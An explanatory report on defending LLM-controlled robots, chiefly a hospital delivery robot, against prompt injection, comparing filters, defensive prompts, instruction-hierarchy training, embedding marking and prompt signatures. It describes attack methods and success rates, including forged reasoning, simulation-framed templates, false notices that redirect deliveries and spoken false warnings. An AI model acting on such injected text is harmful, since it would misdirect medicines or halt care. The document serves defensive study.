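A text filter can check the words on a sign only after another program has extracted them. When Dorzhiev applied the firewall to the text from his five test images, it allowed the harmless one and blocked the four with known attacks. The test was small and used only known wordings, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle disguised text on a real wall.

Extracting the text from an image may help even if none of it is deleted. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) compares several defences for models that accept images, including lower image quality and warnings in the system prompt. Text extraction reduced successful attacks most consistently. The best set-up gave the model all the extracted text and a reminder of the user's task. With it, attacks succeeded 21%, 6% and 5% of the time on three models. The researchers designed the images to attack unprotected models and did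 not adapt them to these defences.

A robot can't replace its whole camera view with text, because it needs the picture to find doors and people. It could blur the writing in the picture and send the extracted words separately, labelled as text from a sign. This might lose information that depends on position, such as which of two doors a warning refers to.

An attacker can influence the model's answer by making small changes to an image's pixels. Such images can contain no readable words, so text extraction would find nothing. *AVERT* (2026) proposes a defence against them, but it still makes the protected model less useful, mainly because of false positives on clean inputs.

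Researchers often can't measure false positives because existing collections of attacks typically contain no harmless requests (*MPIDetector*, 2026). To test its own detector on images, *MPIDetector* added 72 complex harmless images and 1,000 more from Yoga-82, a collection of yoga poses. The yoga images are an easy test for a filter that will have to handle corridors full of harmless notices.

Signs are likely to cause more false positives. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) examined filters for injected text in images and found that most false positives occurred because the filter detected visible text but didn't check whether it was a hostile instruction. A robot whose filter has this fault could treat every printed warning as an attack.

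A text filter can check only the transcript of a spoken command. Transcription removed the imitation markers from Dorzhiev's spoken attacks, so pattern rules that look for those markers might miss them. Rules about particular words or about both zones could still catch some of the transcripts, but the study reports no test of the firewall on speech. If a robot's model processes sound directly, there may be no transcript to filter.

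The firewall did not check the LiDAR summary. Checking its wording would not have helped much, because a false report of a blocked path reads the same as a true one.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a hospital's robots process 10,000 inputs a day, including signs, spoken phrases and typed requests, and 10 of them are malicious. A filter catches 90% of malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, because 1% of 9,990 is 99.9. The chance that any one alarm is real is

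P(malicious | alarm) = 9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%.

One attack a day also gets through. If attackers adapt and the detection rate falls to 10%, the hospital will get one real alarm a day and still about 100 false ones.

The next table uses the same 10,000 inputs, but with the error rates that Shi and colleagues measured. Those rates come from software agents, so they show only how much the choice of filter could matter.

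| Filter | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 10 | 56 | 15% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 8 | 1,123 | 0.7% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 8 | 2,838 | 0.3% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had false positive rates below 1%, but GPT-4.1 would produce eight times as many false alarms as GPT-4o. A hospital would need thousands of harmless examples from its own wards to tell such low rates apart, so twenty would be far too few.

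When a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks a request, the user can rephrase it. But a robot may be in a doorway, in a lift or handing over a package when its filter raises an alarm, and stopping every time can block a corridor or delay medicine. If staff spend two minutes checking each of 100 false alarms a day, the hospital loses more than three hours of work daily. Staff may then start approving alarms without reading them, including the nine real ones.

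A robot that ignores the suspicious text and drives on avoids the delay, but the text could be a wet-floor warning or a person's request to stop. An emergency stop should therefore never depend on a language filter. For other messages, the robot could slow down, keep its existing destination and ask for help only if the blocked text would affect the job.

If a robot stops at every alarm, an attacker who can't redirect it could still delay deliveries by putting up text that is certain to trigger the filter.

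### A notice no filter can check

The notice that diverts packages from Station 101 can work without suspicious words, fake system messages or claims of authority. A filter that checks only the wording can't tell whether a ward manager or a thief wrote the notice.

Geng and colleagues added false information to documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without protection, 82% with PromptArmor and 81% with PIGuard. PromptGuard reduced it only to 74%. DataSentinel reduced it to 44%, but also lowered the model's score on clean documents. These filters mostly look for signs of an instruction, which a false statement may not contain.

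Giving the judge more context helps only if that context shows whether the notice is true. A judge with access to the original order can detect that the notice conflicts with it, but a genuine closure notice would conflict with it too. To check the notice, the robot needs another source, such as the hospital's list of open stations or a nurse who works there.

The hospital could filter out all sign text before it reaches the planner. This would block the false notice, but it would also remove warnings about wet floors, radiation and patients in isolation. The robot might then take a route that a porter would know to avoid.

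As a compromise, the program that reads signs could fill in a fixed form that allows only a few kinds of report, such as a blocked corridor, a hazard or a possible closure, along with the sign's location and a provenance label. The form would have no field for a new destination, so a false notice could delay a delivery but not redirect it.

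## Can a model be made to rank its system prompt above everything else it reads?

Some hostile text will get past any filter and reach the planner. The robot's response then depends on how much weight the model gives its system prompt. Developers have tried to increase that weight by putting warnings in the prompt, training the model to rank its sources, and marking instructions and data differently inside the model.

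### Warnings in the prompt

A defensive prompt tells the model to treat certain input as untrusted or to put its assigned task first. It is easy to add, but it does not change the model's weights. The warning is text in the same sequence as the attack, and it works only as far as earlier training has taught the model to follow such warnings.

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Western Australia, included one in a framework they published in September 2025 and tested on the robot that had to find a red can. Their security prefix tells GPT-4o that the human instruction may come from an attacker and that its own task comes first if the two conflict. The model must also state in each reply whether it considers the instruction an attack. The framework adds a memory of recent commands and their results, and a collision check in ordinary code. The check allows a move of distance *d* only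 if

*l*(*θ*) − |*d*| ≥ *D* for every angle *θ* from −*r* to *r*,

where *l*(*θ*) is the LiDAR distance to the nearest obstacle in direction *θ* and *D* is the required clearance. If a command fails, GPT-4o gets up to three more tries.

The attacks replaced some or all of the human instructions in a run. Obvious attacks were orders to do something plainly harmful, such as cause a collision. Hijacking attacks were reasonable-sounding orders that led the robot away from the can.

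| Measure | Obvious attack, no defence | Obvious attack, with defence | Hijacking, no defence | Hijacking, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score in simulation (0.50 without attack) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Attacks the model flagged | 25% | 30% | 0% | 32% |
| Seconds per reply (4.7 without attack) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Mission score on a physical robot | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

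A run scores 1 if the robot reaches the can, up to 0.6 if time runs out, and up to 0.3 if the robot gives up after repeated invalid commands. The mission score is therefore not a success rate, because a robot that never reached the can could still average 0.5.

Under obvious attacks, the defence restored the score to its normal level although the model flagged only 30% of them. The collision check may explain much of this recovery, since it would reject an order to hit something whether or not the model flagged the attack. It would not reject an order to drive safely in the wrong direction, and the score recovered much less under hijacking. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested the parts of the defence together, so their results don't show how much the warning helped on its own.

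The headline improvements of 30.8% and 325% are averages of relative changes in several measures, not reductions in the attack success rate. In one environment, the share of attacks detected rose from 2% to 44%, which counts as a 2,100% improvement.

The warning also applies to the channel a nurse would use. In isolated trials, Zhang and colleagues saw the system overreact to harmless changes in wording. A hospital robot with this prefix might question a nurse who has a good reason to change a delivery.

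### Training on an order of priority

In 2024 a team led by Eric Wallace at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority among sources. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, describes how the hierarchy developed. The original order put the system message first, followed by the user message and then results from outside tools. OpenAI later added a level for application developers between the system and the user.

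Under this rule, each source narrows the set of acceptable replies. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies and *C*ᵢ the replies that source *i* allows, counting down from the highest priority. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the system prompt allows deliveries only to the station on the order. A nurse's request to use a particular lift is compatible with that, so the robot honours it. A notice giving a different station conflicts with the system prompt, so the robot ignores it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an ideal in which the model is correctly trained and a strong enough system prompt would defeat most injected instructions.

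Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on exercises that pair a simple high-priority rule, such as a required reply format, with a blank for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the blank with a conflicting request, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. A short program checks whether GPT-5-Mini's reply follows the rule, and the training rewards replies that do. The rules are easy to follow, so a failure usually means GPT-5-Mini got the priority wrong.

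A model could score well by refusing everything, so some exercises contain requests that look forbidden but are allowed. Without these exercises, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

The trained model's average score on 16 tests was 94.1%, up from 84.1%. It resisted every attack in a fixed internal set of prompt injections, compared with 44% before. It also became slightly less useful as a general assistant, with its answers winning 66% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model's, down from 71%.

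People who could revise their attacks still broke the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack the models and added bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The workers broke the original model in 36.2% of their assigned tasks and the trained model in 11.7%. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, the figure fell to 7.1%. The researchers also trained a language model to attack the trained model. The attacking model's success rate was low at first but rose during training.

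Later methods change how the model learns this ranking. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) has the model reason about whether a request conflicts with the system prompt and carry out the parts that don't conflict. *HIPO* (2026) treats obedience to the system prompt as a constraint and makes the model as helpful to the user as that constraint permits.

Hospitals may need more levels than these models have. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which gives ten pairs of sources that can conflict (*k* levels give *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs). A robot that ranked its maker, the hospital, a pharmacist, a nurse, a patient and a sign would have six levels and fifteen pairs. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer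 than five levels, each tied to a fixed label, and it is unclear whether they can handle many more.

The ranking also works only if the robot's software puts each source at the right level. Zhang and colleagues' robot sent the human instruction and the camera picture together as a user message, so even a perfectly trained model would have no reason to rank the instruction above a sign in the picture. To rank the sign lower, a designer would have to extract its text and send it at the lowest level.

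Some signs should influence the robot, however. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. If a nurse tells the robot to follow the signs to radiology, those signs become part of her order, and the model has to judge how far her permission extends. Existing tests of the hierarchy reveal little about how well a robot would do this. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, one of the broader tests, supplies ready-made tool calls instead of letting the model choose actions in a changing environment.

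### Why the labels don't always hold

A model may obey a sign labelled as low priority because it disregards the label, or because the label hardly affected how it processed the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

Researchers put the same web text under five labels, including user, tool and the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with an openly available OpenAI model. The classifier scored the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning under the correct labels and 83% with the labels removed. The score was again 85% when the reasoning was labeled as user text, so style had a much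 stronger effect than the label.

Attacks tended to succeed more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make software agents leak a file, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a separate test with forged reasoning, Ye and colleagues reworded each forgery to remove the model's characteristic style but kept the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the style was a cause of the attacks' success.

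Training can therefore raise a model's test scores by teaching it what attacks usually sound like, without teaching it to track where text came from. This would fit Leong's finding that GPT-5.5 refused one style of unauthorised request and obeyed another. A robot could give a notice worded like a nurse's order some of the weight of a real order, however the software labels the notice.

### Marking data inside the model

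In 2024, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* tested nine models and found none with a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and remained useful.

*ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "stop" has the same embedding in a system prompt as it does when written on a wall. ASIDE rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and changing each pair (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). Instruction tokens keep their original embeddings, so the two kinds of token differ from the model's first layer onward. The researchers then trained the altered models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks,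 with no examples of attacks, so that the models could learn to use this difference.

Across six models, ASIDE reduced the average success rate of indirect attacks on all four test sets, from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6% to 28.1%, and 45% to 36%. The effect varied widely between models. On one set, the rate fell from 47% to 8% for Qwen3-8B but barely changed for Llama 2 7B. The success rate of direct attacks fell by about nine percentage points on two test sets, by three on another, and not at all on the last.

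When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself was protecting the model.

Software outside the model assigns the mark, so an attacker can't change it by writing a better sign. But the model can still act on the sign. Data must influence the plan for the robot to respond to a wet-floor warning, and the model learns from examples what kind of influence to allow. The tests used fairly small models, single exchanges and fixed attacks, so they don't show what an attacker who adapts to ASIDE could achieve. A hospital that rents a cloud model can't add the rotation on its own.

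*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that preventing every attack is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and don't enforce a separation between them. ASIDE removes part of this shared representation by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, but those tokens still mix with instructions in later layers. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and an imperfect protection might still fail very rarely.

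### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, which comes from a public contest. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants attacked software agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

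About 3% of the attacks succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks, 0.5%, followed by two smaller Claude models at 1.0% and 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability did not explain the differences, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

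Forged reasoning was the most successful of 27 strategies, with a success rate of 4.3%, which fits Ye and colleagues' account of how models confuse sources. Telling the model to suppress its safety checks succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promises or threats 4.0%. These rates are only slightly above the average for all attempts. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

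Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally broken Opus were unusually powerful, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. In a sign of progress, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. All these models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

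A hospital that chose a planner like Opus 4.5 over one like Gemini 2.5 Pro would cut successful attacks by a factor of 17, if the results carried over to robots. The participants also had advantages over an attacker with a printed notice, because they could see the agent's whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause and got immediate feedback.

But a determined attacker doesn't stop after one attempt. For every model in the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of effective attacks. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Only 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded against Guo and colleagues' trained model, but workers who averaged 52 attempts per task broke it in 11.7% of tasks. Successful attacks can also be reused. More than half of those that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked on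 them again, and an attack posted on a wall is repeated whenever a robot passes.

This second argument is decisive for a limit that must hold every time, such as never handing a controlled drug to a stranger. The training is still useful because it defeats most casual attempts and leaves fewer bad plans for later checks to catch.

### Warnings that break no rule

A false alarm could stop even a model that ranks its sources perfectly, as Steinberg and Gal demonstrated in April 2026 in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. They inserted short, plausible safety warnings into a robot's audio transcript. An attacker who only wants the robot to stop working could do the same with a hidden loudspeaker or by tampering with the transcription service.

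Steinberg and Gal simulated a home robot's decisions without a physical machine. At each decision, the model received its task, a generated picture of a room, the conversation so far and the audio transcript, then chose from 25 actions. The 15 attack phrases had at most five words each. Some were commands to stop, in English or Chinese, and the others reported a hazard.

This table shows how often the robot halted with each of the three tested ways of connecting people to it, averaged over all phrases and system prompts.

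| How speech and orders arrive | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and bystanders share one transcript | 8.1% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| The transcript labels speakers as verified or unknown | 10.4% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| The operator types, and only bystanders are in the transcript | 3.9% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

Typed orders helped with every model. Speaker labels clearly helped only InternVL, although they marked the warning as coming from an unknown voice.

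The rates were much higher for the most effective phrases. The next table compares an ordinary system prompt with six defensive ones, using the top five phrases. Disruption includes halts, false calls for human help, and replies that acknowledge the warning but don't continue the task.

| Rule in the system prompt | Halts, average of four models | All disruption, average | All disruption, lowest and highest model |
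|---|---|---|---|
| None; treat audio as trusted | 67.6% | 72.1% | 45% and 96% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% | 44% and 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% | 11% and 86% |
| Slow down and alert the operator, but don't halt | 24.2% | 53.0% | 25% and 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% | 14% and 100% |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% | 5% and 98% |
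| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% | 5% and 87% |

No rule worked well on every model. When instructed to ignore all audio, Qwen halted in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning and stalled. Qwen also stalled fairly often with no attack, so Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of its 98% disruption rate to the false warnings.

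An attacker can partly defeat the rule about three warnings by sending three different warnings. In tests, three different phrases halted Gemini in 98.3% of trials, compared with 80% for the same phrase repeated three times. For InternVL, the figures were 79.2% and 29.2%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That is sensible when the warnings come from separate sensors, but here the attacker sent them all.

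The rules that reduced false stops also made the robot less responsive to real danger. When told to ignore audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A false warning can use the same words as a true one. Unless the model has other evidence about the hazard, a prompt can make it more or less likely to halt for both kinds of warning, but can't help it tell them apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title, that prompts change how readily a model reacts more than how well it distinguishes between cases.

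Other evidence can distinguish the two. Reports of hazards that a camera could check, such as a spill, halted the robot in 2% to 4% of trials, while a report of a fault inside the motor, which a camera could not see, halted it in 11%.

When there is no way to check, stopping is often the right decision. If *p* is the chance that a warning is true, *H* the harm of ignoring a true one and *D* the cost of a needless stop, the robot should halt when

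*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If an injury is a thousand times worse than a delay, the robot should halt whenever the chance that a warning is real exceeds about 0.1%. It should therefore halt even if 99 warnings in 100 are false, so an attacker can keep it stopped by playing false warnings through a loudspeaker.

The ordinary prompt told the robot to keep people safe and treated speech in the room as trustworthy, so a robot that halted because of a false report was following its instructions. Instruction hierarchy training resolves conflicts between orders, and the attack created no such conflict under that prompt. The defensive prompts did create one. If a model had been told to ignore audio, it broke that rule by halting. Models told to accept only a registered voice had no way to check the voice from a transcript.

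Removing the model's safety training wouldn't solve the problem. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen without this training, and it halted in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. It also disrupted its own work far more often than the original did when nobody was attacking it. They recommend verifying speakers before transcription and not relying on the language model alone for safety-critical decisions. In a hospital, a temperature sensor on the motor could show whether a spoken report of overheating was true.

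## What does a digital signature on a system prompt prove?

Defensive prompts and instruction training both depend on the system prompt being the one the operator approved. An attacker who can change that text doesn't need a sign or a loudspeaker to give the robot hostile instructions. A line added to the stored prompt reaches the planner with every request, whereas a sign works only while the robot can read it.

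*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes several ways to make such a change. An intruder can exploit a flaw in the application, or in a software library it depends on, and edit the prompt. Someone can intercept the prompt on its way to the model. A supplier can distribute software that already contains a hostile prompt. Guo and Cai altered the system prompts of five models on tasks such as sorting spam and comparing numbers. A plainly worded hostile instruction worked on every model and task, without any jailbreak. They graded the effects only as high, partial or absent, so the study gives no success rates.

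A digital signature can expose many of these changes before the robot acts on them.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. The same text always has the same hash, but changing "Station 101" to "Station 103" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

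A hash alone reveals accidental damage. It doesn't stop an intruder, who can edit the prompt, calculate the new hash and store it beside the text. A signature adds a secret. The operator generates two linked keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the robots. For a message *m* with hash *H*(*m*), the operator computes

*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)),

and the robot later computes

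Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *σ*).

Verification returns true only if the signature *σ* was made with the matching private key and the message has not changed since. The robot checks signatures with the public key, which cannot create them, so an intruder who copies that key still cannot sign a prompt.

Other systems use one secret key both to create the mark and to check it, so any machine that can check a mark can also forge one. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes software that compares each prompt with its known hash at installation and refuses any that doesn't match. It protects its record of installed files with a shared key, derived by default from the record's location on disk. This catches accidental edits, but a hostile program running under the same user account can read the key and forge a valid mark.

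### A signed prompt on the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital's delivery robots share a system prompt that limits them to public corridors and to the station named in each order. The hospital and the maker have just approved version 7. They want the signature to cover the text, the fleet it applies to, the version number and an expiry date.

A program first puts these fields into a canonical encoding, a single agreed way of writing the same content. The encoding fixes the order of the fields, the spacing, the date format and the character set. Without it, two files with identical fields could differ in order or spacing, so their hashes would differ and the robot would reject a genuine prompt. The encoding must also mark where each field ends. If the program ran the fields together, "Station 10" followed by "1 package" would produce the same characters as "Station 101" followed by " package",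 and one signature would be valid for both.

The rest of the process has five steps:

1. An administrator signs the hash on a computer that has no connection to the robots. The private key stays there.
2. The server that runs the planner receives the prompt and the signature. It already has the public key, which the hospital installed separately.
3. At start-up, a program called the verifier encodes the stored prompt again, calculates its hash and checks the signature.
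4. Before each call to the model, the verifier checks the copy that the prompt builder is about to send, because someone could have changed it after start-up.
5. If either check fails, the server does not call the model. The robot accepts no new jobs, stops somewhere safe with its drawer locked and alerts staff.

If robots refuse to run a prompt that fails the signature check, anyone who can corrupt one character of the file can take the whole fleet out of service. An unsigned fallback prompt would keep the robots running, but an attacker could then damage the signed prompt to make them use the unsigned one.

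A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this prompt and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the prompt's rules are sensible. Guo and Cai wrote some poisoned examples in which every conclusion was correct but the reasoning was faulty. An approver who checked only the conclusions might sign them.

A signature also doesn't make the model follow the system prompt. The verifier is an ordinary program that returns true or false, and the model receives only text. In the probability given earlier, P(next token | *s*, *u*, *c*), the signature guarantees that *s* is the approved system prompt, but an attacker can still choose *c*, the words on the wall. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise that nobody can alter a robot's system prompt, even if the robot sometimes fails to follow it.

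Whether the check reveals an altered prompt depends on where the change happens.

| How the hostile text gets in | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits the stored prompt | Yes, unless the intruder can also change the verifier or its public key |
| A flawed library alters the prompt during assembly | Only if the check comes after the library has finished |
| Someone changes the prompt on its way to the model | Only if another verifier checks it on arrival |
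| A supplier ships a hostile prompt with the software | No, if the supplier's own key signed it |

### Signed-Prompt and its secret word

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposed an early defence that "signs" sensitive orders by changing their wording. When an authorised user gives such an order, another program replaces the important word with a made-up string of letters. The model learns to issue the real command only when it receives that string, and to return an error when it receives the ordinary word. These "signatures" are not cryptographic, since the scheme has no hash, key pair or verifier.

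Suo's string works like a password. Unlike a true signature, which is valid for only one message, it works in any sentence, so an attacker who learns it can use it in their own orders. The method also relies on the language model to recognise the string and ignore everything else.

Suo tested a single command, deletion, on a version of GPT-4 and on a smaller model trained for the purpose. No attack produced the real deletion command on either model. The smaller model correctly handled 86.67% of direct genuine requests and 73.34% of those in several languages. Suo's attackers did not know the secret string, so the test did not measure what would happen after a leak. On a ward, staff would find the string as hard to keep secret as a spoken passphrase.

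### Prompt Fencing

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses real signatures. It puts each segment of a prompt inside a "fence", a pair of tags like those in a web page. The opening tag gives the segment's type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted), and can also give a source and a time. A signature made with SHA-256 and the Ed25519 signature method covers both the content and these labels. On the hospital robot, the operator's rules would be trusted instructions and the words on a sign would be untrusted content.

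A program called the security gateway checks every fence before the prompt goes to the model. If one fails, it rejects the whole prompt.

Signing a stranger's notice protects its provenance label, so an intruder can't change "untrusted" to "trusted" unnoticed. The signature does not prove that the notice's content can be trusted. The label is only as accurate as the software that assigns it. In Dorzhiev's simulated robot, printed text and speech arrived on one topic, so a program could not have labelled them differently.

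Peh tested the method in October 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews, some of which contained a command to give a very high score. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded (141 of 150 on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini). With fences, none of 300 attacks succeeded.

Current models have no built-in understanding of fences, so Peh also added instructions never to obey commands inside an untrusted fence. The two conditions differ in their tags, signatures and instructions, and Peh did not test unsigned fences with the same instructions, or the instructions alone. The signatures can't explain the fall in successful attacks, because the hostile reviews sat inside correctly signed untrusted fences. The gateway passed these reviews, and the models then did not follow the commands in them. Plain tags with the same instructions would probably have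 worked equally well.

The 0 of 300 result is therefore mainly evidence that a defensive prompt can stop one style of attack when nobody has adapted the attack to the defence. Peh calls the work a proof of concept and recommends broader tests. He also compares his 100% prevention rate with 77% for CaMeL, but CaMeL's figure is the share of tasks it completed, not attacks it stopped.

The signature matters when an attacker imitates a fence. Peh tried this once, with a false closing tag followed by a false "trusted" fence. The gateway rejected the prompt because the signature was invalid. With unsigned tags, it could not have detected the forgery. One trial is enough because the outcome follows from the mathematics of the signature, as long as the key stays secret.

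If a robot rejects the whole prompt, though, a notice containing imitation fence tags could halt its planner every time the camera captured it. Software can avoid this by encoding the characters that form tags before it puts outside text into a fence.

Peh reports that the checks took 0.224 seconds for 100 requests on a laptop, or 2.24 milliseconds each. That was 0.043% of the total running time, because the models took about five seconds to reply to each request.

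Similar proposals also check text before it reaches the model. *A2AS* (2025) marks each prompt with a hash of its origin, content and metadata, and lets engineers reject any prompt that doesn't match its hash. Such a hash can prove origin only if it is calculated using a secret. Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method that protects software updates, in which a program checks each text's signature against a list of trusted public keys.

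### Authenticated prompts and context

A planner also writes prompts of its own. An order to deliver a package may lead it to write a request to another program, for example to call a lift. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign these derived prompts too. Each one carries its text, an identifier, details of the prompt it came from, a policy and a signature. The policy lists allowed resources *A* and denied resources *D*. A new prompt combines its parent's policy with the rules of the tool it calls and those of the organisation:

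*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

Everyone has to allow a resource for it to be available, and anyone can forbid it. Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about chains of such prompts:

- Permissions never grow from one prompt to the next.
- A resource that one prompt denies stays denied in every prompt derived from it.
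- No chain can be longer than a set limit.
- No later prompt can regain access to something the original order denied.

The proofs are short because the design guarantees the results. An intersection contains only what all of the intersected sets share, and the software enforces the length limit by rejecting longer chains.

The theorems assume that nobody breaks the cryptography or tampers with the registry of agents and their keys, and that the model provider returns its model's output unchanged. They also depend on someone having written the right policy, and Rajagopalan and Rao call this dependence their biggest limitation. If the hospital's policy for a delivery allows only Station 101, a plan for Station 103 fails regardless of the notice, but if the policy allows every station, the diversion violates none of the theorems.

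A program that checks each action provides the protection, and the signatures protect the policy that this program reads. Signed mission tokens apply the same idea to a robot's job.

The published steps may also have a gap. The paper says that the enforcement program verifies the parent's signature, but its pseudocode checks only the caller's signature and then reads the policy attached to the request. If a real system followed the pseudocode exactly, a dishonest agent with a valid key could attach a wider policy than its parent's, and only the tool's and the organisation's rules would then restrict the agent.

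For the agent's memory, Rajagopalan and Rao use a hash chain. After each action, the software computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ *r*),

where *H*ₙ is the previous hash, *σ* the signature on the request, *r* the result, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so if an intruder inserts a false entry, every later hash fails to match. Each request also includes a sequence number that must equal the current one, which prevents an attacker from sending an old request again.

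A hash chain detects changes to the record, but it can't detect a false entry added in the normal way. If the camera correctly reads a false notice about Station 101, the notice enters the chain as a genuine result and is preserved there.

The paper reports 100% detection, no false positives and 1.8% overhead across six categories of attack, which it calls exhaustive. It doesn't give the number of trials for any category, and says a full evaluation will follow "upon acceptance". For one category, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request, the defence relies partly on a language model that scores how far an action has drifted from the original order, and that part has no cryptographic guarantee. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security and built the system on that company's platform. His interest in the product doesn't make the result wrong, but others can't judge it without trial counts.

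### Signed and unsigned orders compared

A later study, *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), includes the control that Peh's lacks, though it used office software instead of robots. It tested teams of language-model agents on invented tasks whose answers a program could score exactly. One agent listed the requirements in the user's request, each as an exact quotation with a rule that a program could check. The program signed the list. Other agents then worked on the task, and the program compared their final decision with the list.

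A signature helps a great deal when someone changes a message in transit. In one attack, software between the agents altered a requirement after the signing stage. With Qwen3-8B, teams using unsigned lists broke the altered requirement 79.2% of the time, while teams using signed lists never broke it. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Next, Chen and colleagues placed one hostile line in the material that the first agent read, before the program signed anything. The table shows how often the final decision broke a requirement despite the signed list. The last column covers a stricter pre-signing check that they designed afterwards.

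| Model | Unsafe decisions, no attack | Unsafe decisions, hostile line before signing | Harmless requests the stricter check refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

In every unsafe decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. The stricter check stopped all of them, but Chen and colleagues describe this as a best case because they took the check's word lists from the attack texts themselves. Using signed lists instead of ordinary structured messages also lowered the share of tasks that gpt-oss-20b completed correctly by 28.7 percentage points across all the threats.

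The same problem would arise in a hospital if a language model turned a nurse's sentence into a signed delivery order. If the model had read the notice about Station 101 before filling in the destination, the order could have a valid signature but name the wrong station. If the system showed the nurse the completed order and signed it only after she approved, she could catch the mistake.

### Live data in a signed template

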